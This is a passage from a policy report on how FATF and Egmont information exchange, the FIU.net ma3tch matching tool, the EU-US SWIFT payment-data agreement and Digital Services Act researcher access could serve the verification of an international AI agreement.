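The FATF's standards provide another route to financial data. According to the interpretive note in *Recommendation 40*, published by CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean sister body, governments should let their authorities exchange information with "non-counterparts" (authorities of a different kind) indirectly, through one or more other authorities. The note encourages but doesn't require governments to allow direct exchange. Whoever makes the request must say for what purpose and on whose behalf.

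A verification body would send its question to an American agency, which would pass it to FinCEN, and FinCEN would pass it to the European unit. The answer would come back by the same path, and the European unit would have to consent to the verification body receiving it. However, the note was written for authorities with a role in combating money laundering or terrorism, so the parties to an AI agreement would need to give the body such a role or treat each request as an American one.

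The need for consent would be hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because a European financial intelligence unit that let its answer go to the treaty's technical body would also be sending it to the US and Chinese governments. The unit could reasonably object that the body can't protect the information. A workable agreement would have to let the body withhold some records from its own members.

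The EU has passed laws that connect bodies other than FIUs to its FIU network. Transparency International EU (2026) describes a two-way flow of intelligence between national units and two EU bodies, the European Public Prosecutor's Office and the anti-fraud office OLAF, in cases that affect the Union's finances. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has also drafted standards on passing information on, which the European Commission still has to adopt. AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026) would permit this by default and require a unit that wants to restrict it to give a reason. The default would cover the receiving country's own authorities, the two EU bodies in cases where they are competent, and any foreign units named in the request. It would not cover an international treaty organisation, so a verification body of that kind would need the separate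 option in which the unit names each recipient.

### China and Russia

China joined the FATF in 2007 and helps set its standards and decide which countries it lists. China's financial intelligence unit, which is part of the central bank, had not joined the Egmont Group when the FATF evaluated the country in 2019. It exchanged information through agreements with individual countries, including one it signed with FinCEN, the US unit, in 2015. The FATF therefore holds China's laws to the same standards as US laws, but the exchange of records between the two countries depends on a bilateral arrangement that either side can let lapse. An AI agreement between them would need its own clause on financial records.

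The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and AMLP Forum reports that the FATF maintained the suspension in February 2026. Russia lost its place in the FATF's meetings, but it must still follow the standards and remains in the FATF's regional group for Eurasia. The suspension was a response to the war and had little to do with Russia's controls on money laundering. If an AI agreement relied on the same organisation, an unrelated political break could exclude a major party from the meetings where members discuss compliance.

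### Matching names without handing them over

An Egmont request reveals the suspect's name to the unit that receives it. Intelligence services may not want to disclose the name, and doing so is unfair to people who turn out to have no connection with the case. FIU.net, the secure network through which the EU's units exchange information, partly solves this problem with a function called ma3tch. It lets one unit find out whether another already has information on a person without either opening its files.

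*Ma3tch* (2013), the paper that introduced the technology, expands the name as "autonomous anonymous analysis". According to FCInet, a sister network for tax and financial-crime investigators, an agency chooses some of its records, turns them into a coded filter and decides which partners receive it. Each partner compares its own records with the filter on its own computers. The system reveals only the hits, which the two agencies then confirm and follow up.

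FCInet doesn't publish the mathematics, but a Bloom filter, which is a compact encoding of a list that names can be checked against, can serve as an example. Suppose the European unit wants to encode 1 million names. It starts with a row of 10 million bits, all set to 0. It runs each name through seven hash functions, formulas that each convert the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a name, a partner calculates the same seven positions. The name isn't on the list if any of those bits is still 0, and it probably is if all seven are 1.

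A false match occurs when other names happen to have set all seven of a company's bits. After a million entries, about 1 − e^(−0.7), or 50.3%, of the bits are set to 1, so the chance that all seven are 1 by accident is about 0.503^7, or 0.8%. If American investigators check 5,000 companies, they should expect about 41 false matches. If five of the companies are in the European files, the investigators should expect about 46 hits and won't know which five are real until they send requests about all of them.

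A bigger filter solves that problem. With 20 million bits and 14 hash functions, the false-match rate falls to about 0.007%, or one false match in every three batches of 5,000. The file would still be only 2.5 megabytes.

A more accurate filter protects privacy less, though, because anyone who holds it and knows the formulas can test any name. Suppose a partner ran a register of 500,000 companies through the smaller filter, and 2,000 of them were in the European unit's files. It would get about 6,100 hits, a third of them correct. The bigger filter would give it a nearly perfect list of those 2,000 companies. A secret key keeps outsiders from doing this, but the partners need the key. Governments that distrust each other, as the parties to an AI agreement probably would, should therefore not hold one another's filters. A neutral operator could run the comparison for them and limit the number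 of names each side may test.

Spelling differences can also cause missed matches. A Bloom filter always finds a name entered in exactly the same form, but "Limited" and "Ltd" produce different positions in the filter. Designers can encode fragments of names to catch such variants, but researchers have shown that an attacker can work out the names from some filters built this way.

In *Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action*, Balboni and Macenaite (2013) studied how the EU's financial intelligence units use ma3tch and judged it a valuable example of building privacy into a system. They concluded that it makes the data anonymous, provided that organisational safeguards support the technology. The European Commission now calls the searches "pseudonymous", in an announcement quoted in *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (Global Government Fintech,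 2025). The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it does cover pseudonymous data, which somebody can link back to a person. A verification body should therefore expect to need a legal basis even for a coded list.

Units were slow to use the matching function, which they gained in 2014. Only 18 had used it by December 2017, and units had 126 filters in place by April 2018. The Commission upgraded the network in February 2025, and the new version was due to connect 30 national units and Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission will hand the network to AMLA by July 2027. The European Union's *Article 30 Protected channels of communication* (2024) allows units in non-EU countries and "other authorities" to communicate over FIU.net, but it mentions only national units and EU bodies as partners in matching, and EU bodies may match only within their mandates. AMLA can cut off anyone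 who endangers the security of the data.

For an AI agreement, private matching would be most useful for comparing an intelligence service's list of suspected front companies with the bank reports that financial intelligence units hold, but it would not find a company that nobody suspects.

### Suspicion that travels

A false match may have consequences for a person even if investigators later drop the case. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that suspicion used to be a judgement that an identifiable person made about a particular transaction in a particular country. Banks increasingly leave the first step to AI models that continuously score customers by how closely they resemble patterns in data from many countries. The paper calls the resulting power "algorithmic extraterritoriality", meaning that an institution can affect people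 abroad because it can see their data, whether or not its government claims authority over them.

In one example, a customer makes a lawful payment in one country. The bank's parent group processes it in another country, where a model raises the customer's risk score because of whom they deal with or where those people live. The group then shares the score internally, and the customer's payments are delayed or an account is closed in a third country. The customer can't easily object, because laws against tipping off suspects keep the reasons secret, and the bank, the software supplier and the regulator each control only part of the process.

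EU law offers some protection against automated scoring. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a lender relies heavily on a score, producing that score can itself count as an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts. Pavlidis and his co-authors see this as a sign that courts will look at how much a score actually influences a decision. They acknowledge that the protection is weaker where exemptions for financial surveillance apply.

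The article makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often scores cross borders or how many people they harm. Countries could also already share a human compliance officer's suspicion through an Egmont request. Still, the risk it describes is realistic for AI verification. If one country's software wrongly linked a small cloud reseller to an undeclared programme, the reseller might lose its bank accounts in several other countries and never learn why. A verification body could reduce the harm by recording where each flag came from, letting flags expire and telling every unit that received a flag if it proves false.

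The article also points to a gap that a careful developer could use. If visibility in the data determines who gets examined, a programme that pays domestic suppliers through domestic banks may never be scored abroad.

### Proposals for a FATF for AI

Some researchers have suggested copying the FATF's methods instead of using its network. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries meet them and monitor whether they do. The paper cites the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as examples of bodies that check whether governments adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries. Other states would refuse to import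 products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised hardware.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes to make chip imports depend on compliance. Access to chips would then play the role that access to foreign banks plays in the FATF's system. The threat of losing chip imports would be credible against most countries, because few can make advanced chips themselves. It would be weaker against China, which has been under American chip controls since 2022 and has its own chip industry, and it would not work against the United States at all.

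The FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States or China. Its members decide by consensus, and a new AI body that worked the same way would probably be just as reluctant to list the countries that train the most capable models.

Another difficulty is that the process is slow. Namibia spent more than two years on the grey list for weaknesses that evaluators had reported well before it was listed, while a developer could rent enough chips for a banned training run in under a month. Evaluators would also be grading laws and agencies, so they could give a country a good mark for requiring its cloud companies to identify customers while the shell company in the example was still renting chips there.

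Grading could still help with havens, the countries where a developer would go to register a shell company or rent machines without being questioned. They tend to be small, need foreign banks and imported chips, and have no AI programme of their own to protect. The FATF has been able to influence countries like these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the wider literature, notes that many scholars think it would be inappropriate to copy any single existing institution for AI, and that several overlapping bodies may emerge instead. A grading body would fit into such an arrangement alongside inspectors who look for the AI programmes themselves.

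Governments could also add AI offences to the FATF's list of the categories of crime that every country's money-laundering law must cover. The FATF clarified what counts as environmental crime on that list in October 2021. Smuggling is already listed, so the standards should already cover the proceeds of smuggled chips. Adding undeclared AI training would give national financial intelligence units grounds to exchange reports about it through the Egmont Group, and would make it harder for a unit to refuse consent because its own country's law didn't cover undeclared training.

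The rules on weapons of mass destruction provide a narrower model. They require countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has named. Since 2020, countries and banks have also had to assess the risk that somebody will evade those freezes. The Council could name the backers of an undeclared AI programme in the same way, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto this.

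## The SWIFT agreement on bulk payment records

Financial intelligence units can pass on only what banks have reported or can look up for them. Since 2001 the US Treasury has also received international payment messages in bulk from SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium. Banks use SWIFT's network to send each other instructions about cross-border payments, but SWIFT doesn't hold or move the money. The messages can include the name, address, account number and national identification number of the payer and the recipient, so anyone who can search enough of them can see who has been paying whom.

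### From subpoenas to an agreement

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena SWIFT for messages for terrorism investigations, in a program it called the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. At the time, SWIFT stored identical copies of its messages on two servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. A subpoena served in the United States could therefore cover messages about a payment from a Belgian bank to a Spanish one without the approval of any European authority.

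The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. The central banks that oversee SWIFT had known about it, but Europe's data protection authorities had not. The Belgian authority concluded that SWIFT had broken privacy law. In 2007 the US Treasury gave the EU written commitments on how it would handle the data, and the European Commission appointed an outside expert to check that the Treasury kept them.

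From 1 January 2010, SWIFT ran its network as separate American and European zones, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), so it no longer kept a copy of every message in the United States. EU governments had signed an interim agreement with the United States on 30 November 2009 to continue the data transfers. The Lisbon Treaty took effect the next day and gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected the interim agreement on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196 with 31 abstentions, according to the legislative tracking site Parltrack. Members objected to the bulk transfers and to how little Europeans could do if the US Treasury misused their data.

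The two sides signed a revised text on 28 June, Parliament consented ten days later, and the agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. It required Europol to check American requests and let the Commission appoint an overseer in Washington.

### From a request to a search

Under the *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010), the US Treasury first serves an order on SWIFT in the United States for messages stored in Europe. The order must identify the categories of data, show why terrorism investigators need them, and be as narrow as possible. In practice it specifies message types and regions rather than named suspects. It may not cover payments in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the scheme for ordinary euro transfers across most of Europe.

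The Treasury sends Europol a copy of the order. Once Europol confirms that the order meets these conditions, it becomes binding in the EU as well as in the United States. SWIFT must then deliver the messages, and the transfer complies with EU law. In 2006, SWIFT faced American orders that European regulators said it should not have obeyed in the way it did.

The Treasury holds the messages in bulk, in a separate database that it may not connect to any other. It may run only targeted searches, and before each one an analyst must record existing evidence that gives reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. The agreement also bans data mining and any automated profiling or filtering.

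Independent overseers, one of them chosen by the Commission with American consent, can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification and block any that break the rules. The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receipt unless a search has extracted them. It can keep extracted information for as long as a specific investigation needs it.

The Treasury may share the results of a search, but not the bulk messages it searches. Recipients can include police and security authorities in other countries and "other appropriate international bodies", and they may use the results only as leads in terrorism cases. If a result concerns an EU citizen or resident, that person's country must normally consent before the Treasury shares it with a government outside the EU. European authorities can also ask the Treasury to search on their behalf.

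Officials from both sides review the agreement periodically, and the EU team includes representatives of two data protection authorities. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice, or suspend it immediately if the other side breaks it.

### Searches and leads

The latest published figures appear to be in the Commission's 2022 report, which covers the three years to November 2021. In that period the Treasury sent 33 requests, usually one a month, averaging 136 pages of text and supporting documents. Europol took about two days over each request and approved them all. The next review was due in early 2024.

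Analysts ran 29,807 searches on messages from both the American and European zones. The overseers checked every search within one working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 (about 0.4%) as too broad. SWIFT employed three full-time overseers alongside the Commission's one, so each had to check roughly ten searches per working day. A verification body could afford a similar arrangement.

| | January 2016 to November 2018 | December 2018 to November 2021 |
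|---|---|---|
| Average searches per month | 1,115 | 828 |
| Search requests from European authorities | 402 | 508 |
| Replies containing leads | 292 | 262 |
| Leads in those replies | 70,439 | 47,845 |
| Average leads per reply | 241 | 183 |

Searches fell partly because the pandemic left the Treasury with fewer staff in the office. Each "lead" is a summary of one relevant transaction, so the totals count payments rather than suspects or plots. The Treasury also sent Europe 10,884 unrequested leads. Together with the leads sent on request, these make up the "more than 58,000" investigative leads reported in Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*.

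European investigators used the programme after the terrorist attack in Vienna and to trace people who had travelled to fight in Syria. Most of the evidence for its value comes from examples like these, which the authorities chose themselves. The Treasury doesn't track how often its leads help investigators obtain trial evidence, and it complained that it often hears nothing back. Europol passed on feedback about significant leads from just 15 of the replies.

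### Complaints and official replies

The oldest complaint is that the Treasury receives the records of a vast number of innocent people to search for a few suspects. Officials reply that analysts see only the messages that match a justified search, that the requests have become narrower, and that only 17% of SWIFT's message types now go into the programme. The Treasury won't publish the number of messages because it believes detailed figures would help terrorists work out which message types and regions to avoid. Outsiders therefore can't compare the size of the intrusion with the results.

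Europol's check has also drawn criticism. In 2011 the body that then supervised Europol's data handling reported that early requests were too vague to verify and that American officials had supplied some of the explanation orally. The Treasury has since added more detail, including the names of suspects. But Europol has never rejected a request, and it has little reason to, because it receives almost half of all the leads from the searches. The Commission answers that a police agency has the knowledge to judge a terrorist threat, and that Europol must keep its checking separate from its cooperation with the Treasury.

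Another problem is that a message counts as extracted even if an analyst opens it for only a few seconds and finds it useless, so the five-year deletion limit no longer applies to it. The EU reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes such messages. The Treasury said it was changing its software to return them to the main database, where they would expire with the rest.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the National Security Agency had spied on SWIFT directly, and Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The Commission consulted the Americans, accepted their assurances and kept the agreement. In its 2022 report, the Commission says that the Treasury confirmed on behalf of all American departments and agencies that none had collected SWIFT's messages in the EU outside the agreement. In its written answer, in an annex to the report,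 the Treasury confirms the 2013 assurances but describes only its own conduct.

The reviewers couldn't have settled that question, since they examined the Treasury's searches and not the work of intelligence agencies. Their evidence on the searches was also weak. They looked at 20 in detail and found no violations, but if 5% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have had a 36% chance of including no violations. The overseers, who check every search, provide much stronger protection.

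The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, finished its own examination of the programme in 2020. It called the programme thoughtfully designed and recommended better written guidance for analysts. The board's head noted in The Hill's *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks* that much of the SWIFT data comes from American sources.

### Sending personal data out of the EU

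The 2010 agreement declares that the Treasury protects the data adequately. It remained in force when the GDPR began to apply in 2018 because the GDPR preserved lawful older agreements. A new arrangement would have to satisfy Chapter V of the GDPR, which governs most transfers of personal data out of the EU. Chapter V covers transfers to international organisations as well as to countries, and the GDPR counts any body that two or more countries set up by agreement as an international organisation. Transfers to a verification body would fall under these rules even if it had its headquarters in Vienna.

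The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country or organisation protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. In July 2025 the Commission adopted its first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. Without an adequacy decision, the sender needs safeguards such as a binding instrument between public authorities or a contract on terms the Commission has approved. One of the exceptions to these requirements covers important reasons of public interest, but EU data protection authorities don't accept it as a basis for large-scale, systematic transfers. An order from a foreign court or agency is normally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement.

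Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice made these tests stricter. Both began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. In the first judgment, in 2015, the Court struck down the Safe Harbour decision, under which companies had sent data there for 15 years. It held that a recipient country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. Laws that gave authorities general access to the content of people's communications, or left people without any legal remedy, failed this test.

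The second judgment, in 2020, struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. The Court found that American surveillance law didn't limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson who handled European complaints was no substitute for a court. Companies could still use the Commission's standard contracts, but they had to check whether the recipient's government could override those contracts. If it could, they had to stop sending data.

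The present arrangement is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. President Biden had ordered intelligence agencies to keep surveillance necessary and proportionate, and created a review court for complaints. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports the Commission's 2024 finding that American authorities had put the framework's main elements in place. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the watchdogs the framework relies on. The EU's General Court nevertheless rejected a French politician's challenge to the framework that September. He appealed, and the framework was still in force at the end of 2025.

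The EU-US Data Privacy Framework would be of little use for AI verification even if it stayed in force, because it covers only American companies that sign up to its rules and are subject to the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation. Neither the US Treasury nor an international body can join.

### What the EU would have to sign

A verification body that wanted SWIFT messages in bulk would probably need an international agreement with the EU. EU governments would authorise the talks, and the European Parliament would have to consent to the agreement. Either could first ask the Court of Justice whether the draft was lawful.

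The Court has used this power on air passenger records, which governments also collect in bulk. In 2017 it said that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada as written. The Court accepted that Canada could receive data about every passenger, but said it could not keep data on people who had left the country and shown no sign of being a risk. Automated screening had to use specific and reliable criteria, and a person had to recheck each hit. Canada could pass data to another country only if that country had a comparable agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision. The Atlantic Council's *Avoiding the Next Transatlantic Security Crisis* (2021) warned that the American agreement on passenger records could be the next source of conflict.

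In 2022 the Court also rejected an EU directive's storage of all air passengers' data for five years, which is as long as the Treasury can keep SWIFT messages. The Court has not ruled on the SWIFT agreement, but there is a serious risk that it would reject a new one with the same retention rule.

The rule on onward transfers would be even harder to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which gives China everything the technical body receives. China has no adequacy decision, and the European Parliament or the courts would probably reject an EU agreement that let China receive Europeans' payment records through an intermediary.

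A similar agreement for a verification body would also have to compel SWIFT to cooperate. The US Treasury's orders were already binding under American law, and the 2010 agreement made them binding in Europe. A verification body has no courts or subpoena powers, so the EU would have to create the legal duty itself. The body couldn't ask the Treasury to search on its behalf, because the 2010 agreement limits searches to terrorism, which it defines as involving violence or other dangerous acts intended to intimidate people, coerce governments or destabilise a country. The preamble also says that the agreement sets no precedent for other data transfers.

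The US government might be tempted to bypass the EU. The original subpoenas relied on a president's power to act against foreign threats after declaring a national emergency, and a president could try to use that power again for AI, demanding messages stored in the American zone. This would probably restart the 2006 dispute. Relations over data are already tense. Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) reports serious conflicts with EU law in a leaked draft of another agreement.

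A better design would leave the messages in Europe, where an EU agency would search them for the verification body and send only the results. Far less personal data would then leave the EU. EU governments and Parliament asked for a European system years ago (European Commission, 2013), but the Commission dropped the idea in 2013 because of its cost and its effect on privacy. The Commission revived the idea in *ProtectEU* (2026), which announced a study of a system that should exist by 2030 and cover SEPA payments and cryptocurrency. The system's stated purposes are to track terrorist financing and the proceeds of organised crime, so legislators would have to add AI verification to them.

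### Searching for the shell company

If the EU had such a system and a whistleblower named the shell company from the earlier example, investigators could search several years of its cross-border payments. They might find the foreign firm that funds it, then search for that firm and discover that it also pays two other new companies that rent chips. If overseers worked as quickly as those in Washington, they would clear each search within a working day, whereas a reply through the Egmont Group can take six weeks.

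They could miss the rent itself if they had only the kind of data the Treasury receives. Large American cloud companies often bill European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg. If the shell company were registered in the EU and paid such a subsidiary in euros, the payment would normally be a SEPA transfer, which the 2010 agreement excludes. Payments within the developer's own country might never reach SWIFT, and some payments over networks built outside SWIFT wouldn't either.

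Investigators without a name to search for could do very little under the present rules. A search for every new company that pays a cloud provider more than $1 million a year would be the kind of automated filtering that the agreement bans. The Court's opinion on Canada suggests that the EU could lawfully permit a narrow pattern search with human checks, but many honest start-ups would also match a pattern based on cloud spending.

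The Treasury also had advantages that a verification body would lack. Nearly all the traffic it wanted went through one company, which had offices and computers in the United States. The Treasury could use its own government's intelligence to decide whom to search for. The EU and the United States both feared terrorist attacks, and neither suspected the other of planning them. Parties to an AI agreement, however, would be investigating one another. The American government might welcome searches of Chinese front companies but object to searches of companies that fund American laboratories.

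This would affect the overseers most. The overseers in Washington protect the privacy of people they have no connection to, and the Commission loses nothing when they block a search. Under an AI agreement, an overseer appointed by the suspected country could block a search to protect its government, or reveal what investigators knew by passing on the search terms. Overseers from countries with no stake in the case would have to make these decisions, and even they would need to keep the target's name from their own governments.

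## Vetted-researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

Payment messages could show who funds the shell company, but investigators would need a large online platform's own records to see that the company also runs 300 accounts there. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, already requires the biggest platforms to give internal data to some outsiders, mainly academics.

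Article 40 applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for stricter duties. The Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). They include Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. Article 40 does not apply to banks or cloud providers.

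### Who may ask for what

Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets up three kinds of access. Under Article 40(1), the Commission and the national DSA authority (the Digital Services Coordinator) in the country where the platform has its EU base can each demand the data they need to check that the platform complies with the DSA. Both can also make the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

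Article 40(4) lets the Digital Services Coordinator require a platform to give non-public data to a vetted researcher, whom the coordinator has approved for one particular project. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts and like counts. Researchers request this data directly from the platform, and they can work for a non-profit group instead of a university.

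| Provision | Who receives data | What they receive | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(1) | The Commission and the coordinator in the platform's home country | Data they need to check compliance with the DSA | Checking compliance with the DSA |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Data specified in an approved request, including non-public data | Research on systemic risks in the EU and on platforms' measures against them |
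| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Data visible on the public site or app | Research on systemic risks in the EU |

A researcher with only public data might notice that the 300 accounts post at similar times or repeat each other's phrases, but wouldn't have the login and device records that could tie them to one operator.

### From application to data

Suppose a researcher at a Dutch university wants to know how many fake accounts run on AI models on a platform that has its EU base in Dublin. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), adopted in July 2025, sets out detailed rules for requesting the data. The rules took effect on 29 October, as Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reported.

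The researcher would start with the platform's data catalogue, a published description of the data it holds. The catalogue need not be complete. Researchers may request data it leaves out, but Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that they may not know what those data are.

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal, either to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the Dutch one, which gives a first opinion and forwards the application. The Irish coordinator makes the decision in both cases.

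Article 40(8) sets seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. They must be able to keep the data secure, and must show that their research requires the data and the length of access they request. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. The researcher must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

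If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the security measures. Both the DSA and Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), require the platform to comply.

The platform can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or of its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. Commercial considerations may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

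In this example, the platform would probably object on security grounds, because device records reveal which signals it uses to catch fake accounts, and a leak would help people evade detection. The coordinator would have to consider how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether the planned safeguards reduce it enough. If the platform disagrees with the decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may refuse, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any point.

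| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer in justified cases |
| The platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The platform proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If every step took all the time allowed, the researcher would wait about 233 days, not counting public holidays or a court case. Without mediation, the wait would be about 142 days, still far longer than the shell company's rental.

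The coordinator also decides how the researcher sees the data. The platform may send the data to the researcher, or the researcher may have to work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where approved people can analyse data without receiving a copy. Each user has a personal login, and the operator records who gains access. Either the platform or an outside company can operate the system. An outside operator would suit a verification body better, because a platform could use the access records to infer what the body's investigators suspect.

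In any case, the request would be public. When the coordinator issues a request, it must publish an overview on the portal that includes the research topic, the platform and a description of the data. A developer that read about a request for device records of suspected AI accounts might shut down its own accounts.

### The first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't deliver reliably, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application 114 days later because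 it failed five of the seven conditions.

All three researchers worked at Dutch universities, but they couldn't prove it because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the only languages Coimisiún na Meán accepts, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The team had also written too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed the data and what it would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 is a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof than a grant application, and that a university's lawyers and security staff should help from the start. Under the Irish Act, as published by the Law Reform Commission, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review.

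Before the procedure opened, 116 researchers had answered a survey by Coimisiún na Meán about their needs and the obstacles they expected. Formal applications came in more slowly. Germany's coordinator had received eight by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications across the EU by 19 May 2026. Most asked for social media data, and the research topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

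Most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator will handle most of the work. In the first half of 2026 it had not yet ordered a platform to give anyone data, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson. The note also mentions one reported refusal. The Commission described its May roundtable with the platforms as a way to help start the first requests, which suggests that no platform had received one by then. It is unclear whether any platform has since handed over data. Some coordinators were still introducing researchers to the procedure at the end of the year. Slovenia's, for example, scheduled a briefing for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

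### Enforcement over public data

So far, the Commission has enforced only the rule on public data. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including how it handled researchers' access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had restricted who was eligible, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked scraping, the automatic copying of public pages.

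The decision helps anyone outside the platforms who wants to look for AI-run accounts. According to Digital Watch, it confirms that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their employer or location, or ban scraping by contract. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

The Commission has accepted commitments from the marketplace AliExpress on access to public data. It has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reviewed seven companies' access programmes that December and still found significant barriers. If a platform resisted a request for non-public data for as long as X resisted requests for public data, the logs might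 be gone before the Commission decided.

### What counts as data

The DSA gives researchers access to "data", but neither it nor the detailed rules of 2025 define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this gap benefits the platforms. They tend to read "data" as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, but scholars in some fields need individual posts or internal documents.

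Totals would be nearly useless for finding the 300 accounts, because a table of daily logins by country could not show that the same few devices were logging in to all of them. The Commission's rules support a broader reading, because their examples of data that researchers may request include profiles, networks of relationships and individual users' viewing histories. The list doesn't mention login addresses or device identifiers, but it is open-ended.

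The platform may already have a file that groups accounts by their likely operator. This would be inferred data, which a company derives from users' behaviour rather than collecting from them directly. According to Tech Policy Press, it is unclear whether researchers can obtain inferred data, and outsiders have little chance of checking a platform's objections. If the platform has never grouped its accounts by operator, it can truthfully say that the data don't exist.

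### Whether a verification body could apply

The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The definition covers universities, research institutes and other entities whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that involves research. They must be non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. No company with decisive influence over the organisation may get preferential access to its results. The DSA's preamble adds that civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission.

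A verification body would probably fail this test, because its primary goal would be to check whether parties kept an agreement. A research institute with its own staff and programme could pass, and so could a university team with a grant from the body. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* concludes that researchers anywhere can qualify in principle, because only the purpose of the research has to relate to the EU.

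Accepting money from a verification body shouldn't break the rule on commercial interests, though the research team would have to disclose it. Staff on loan from an AI company would be a bigger problem because their employer competes with the developers they would be investigating, even though they might be the best people to recognise another model's writing.

The research question would limit the team most, because it must concern systemic risks in the EU. Under the DSA, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children, where the risk arises from the platform's design or from how people use it. A network of AI accounts posing as Europeans before an election would fit easily, but a training run in an American data centre would not, because the platform plays no part in it. If the 300 accounts spoke only to Brazilians,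 the team would struggle to show any risk in the EU.

The team would also have to request only the data it needs. Researchers often do this by taking a random sample, but a small sample would leave out most of the accounts in each network the team is looking for. Suppose the platform has 100 million accounts in the EU. A 1% sample would cover a million accounts but include, on average, only three of the 300, and three accounts on one device could easily be mistaken for a family's.

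To see the whole network, the team would need device records for everyone, which the coordinator would probably find disproportionate. It would be better for the team to ask the platform to group accounts by shared devices and release only groups of 50 or more accounts, with codes in place of names. This would exclude nearly all ordinary users, but it depends on the platform already having such groups or agreeing to create them.

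### Passing on the names

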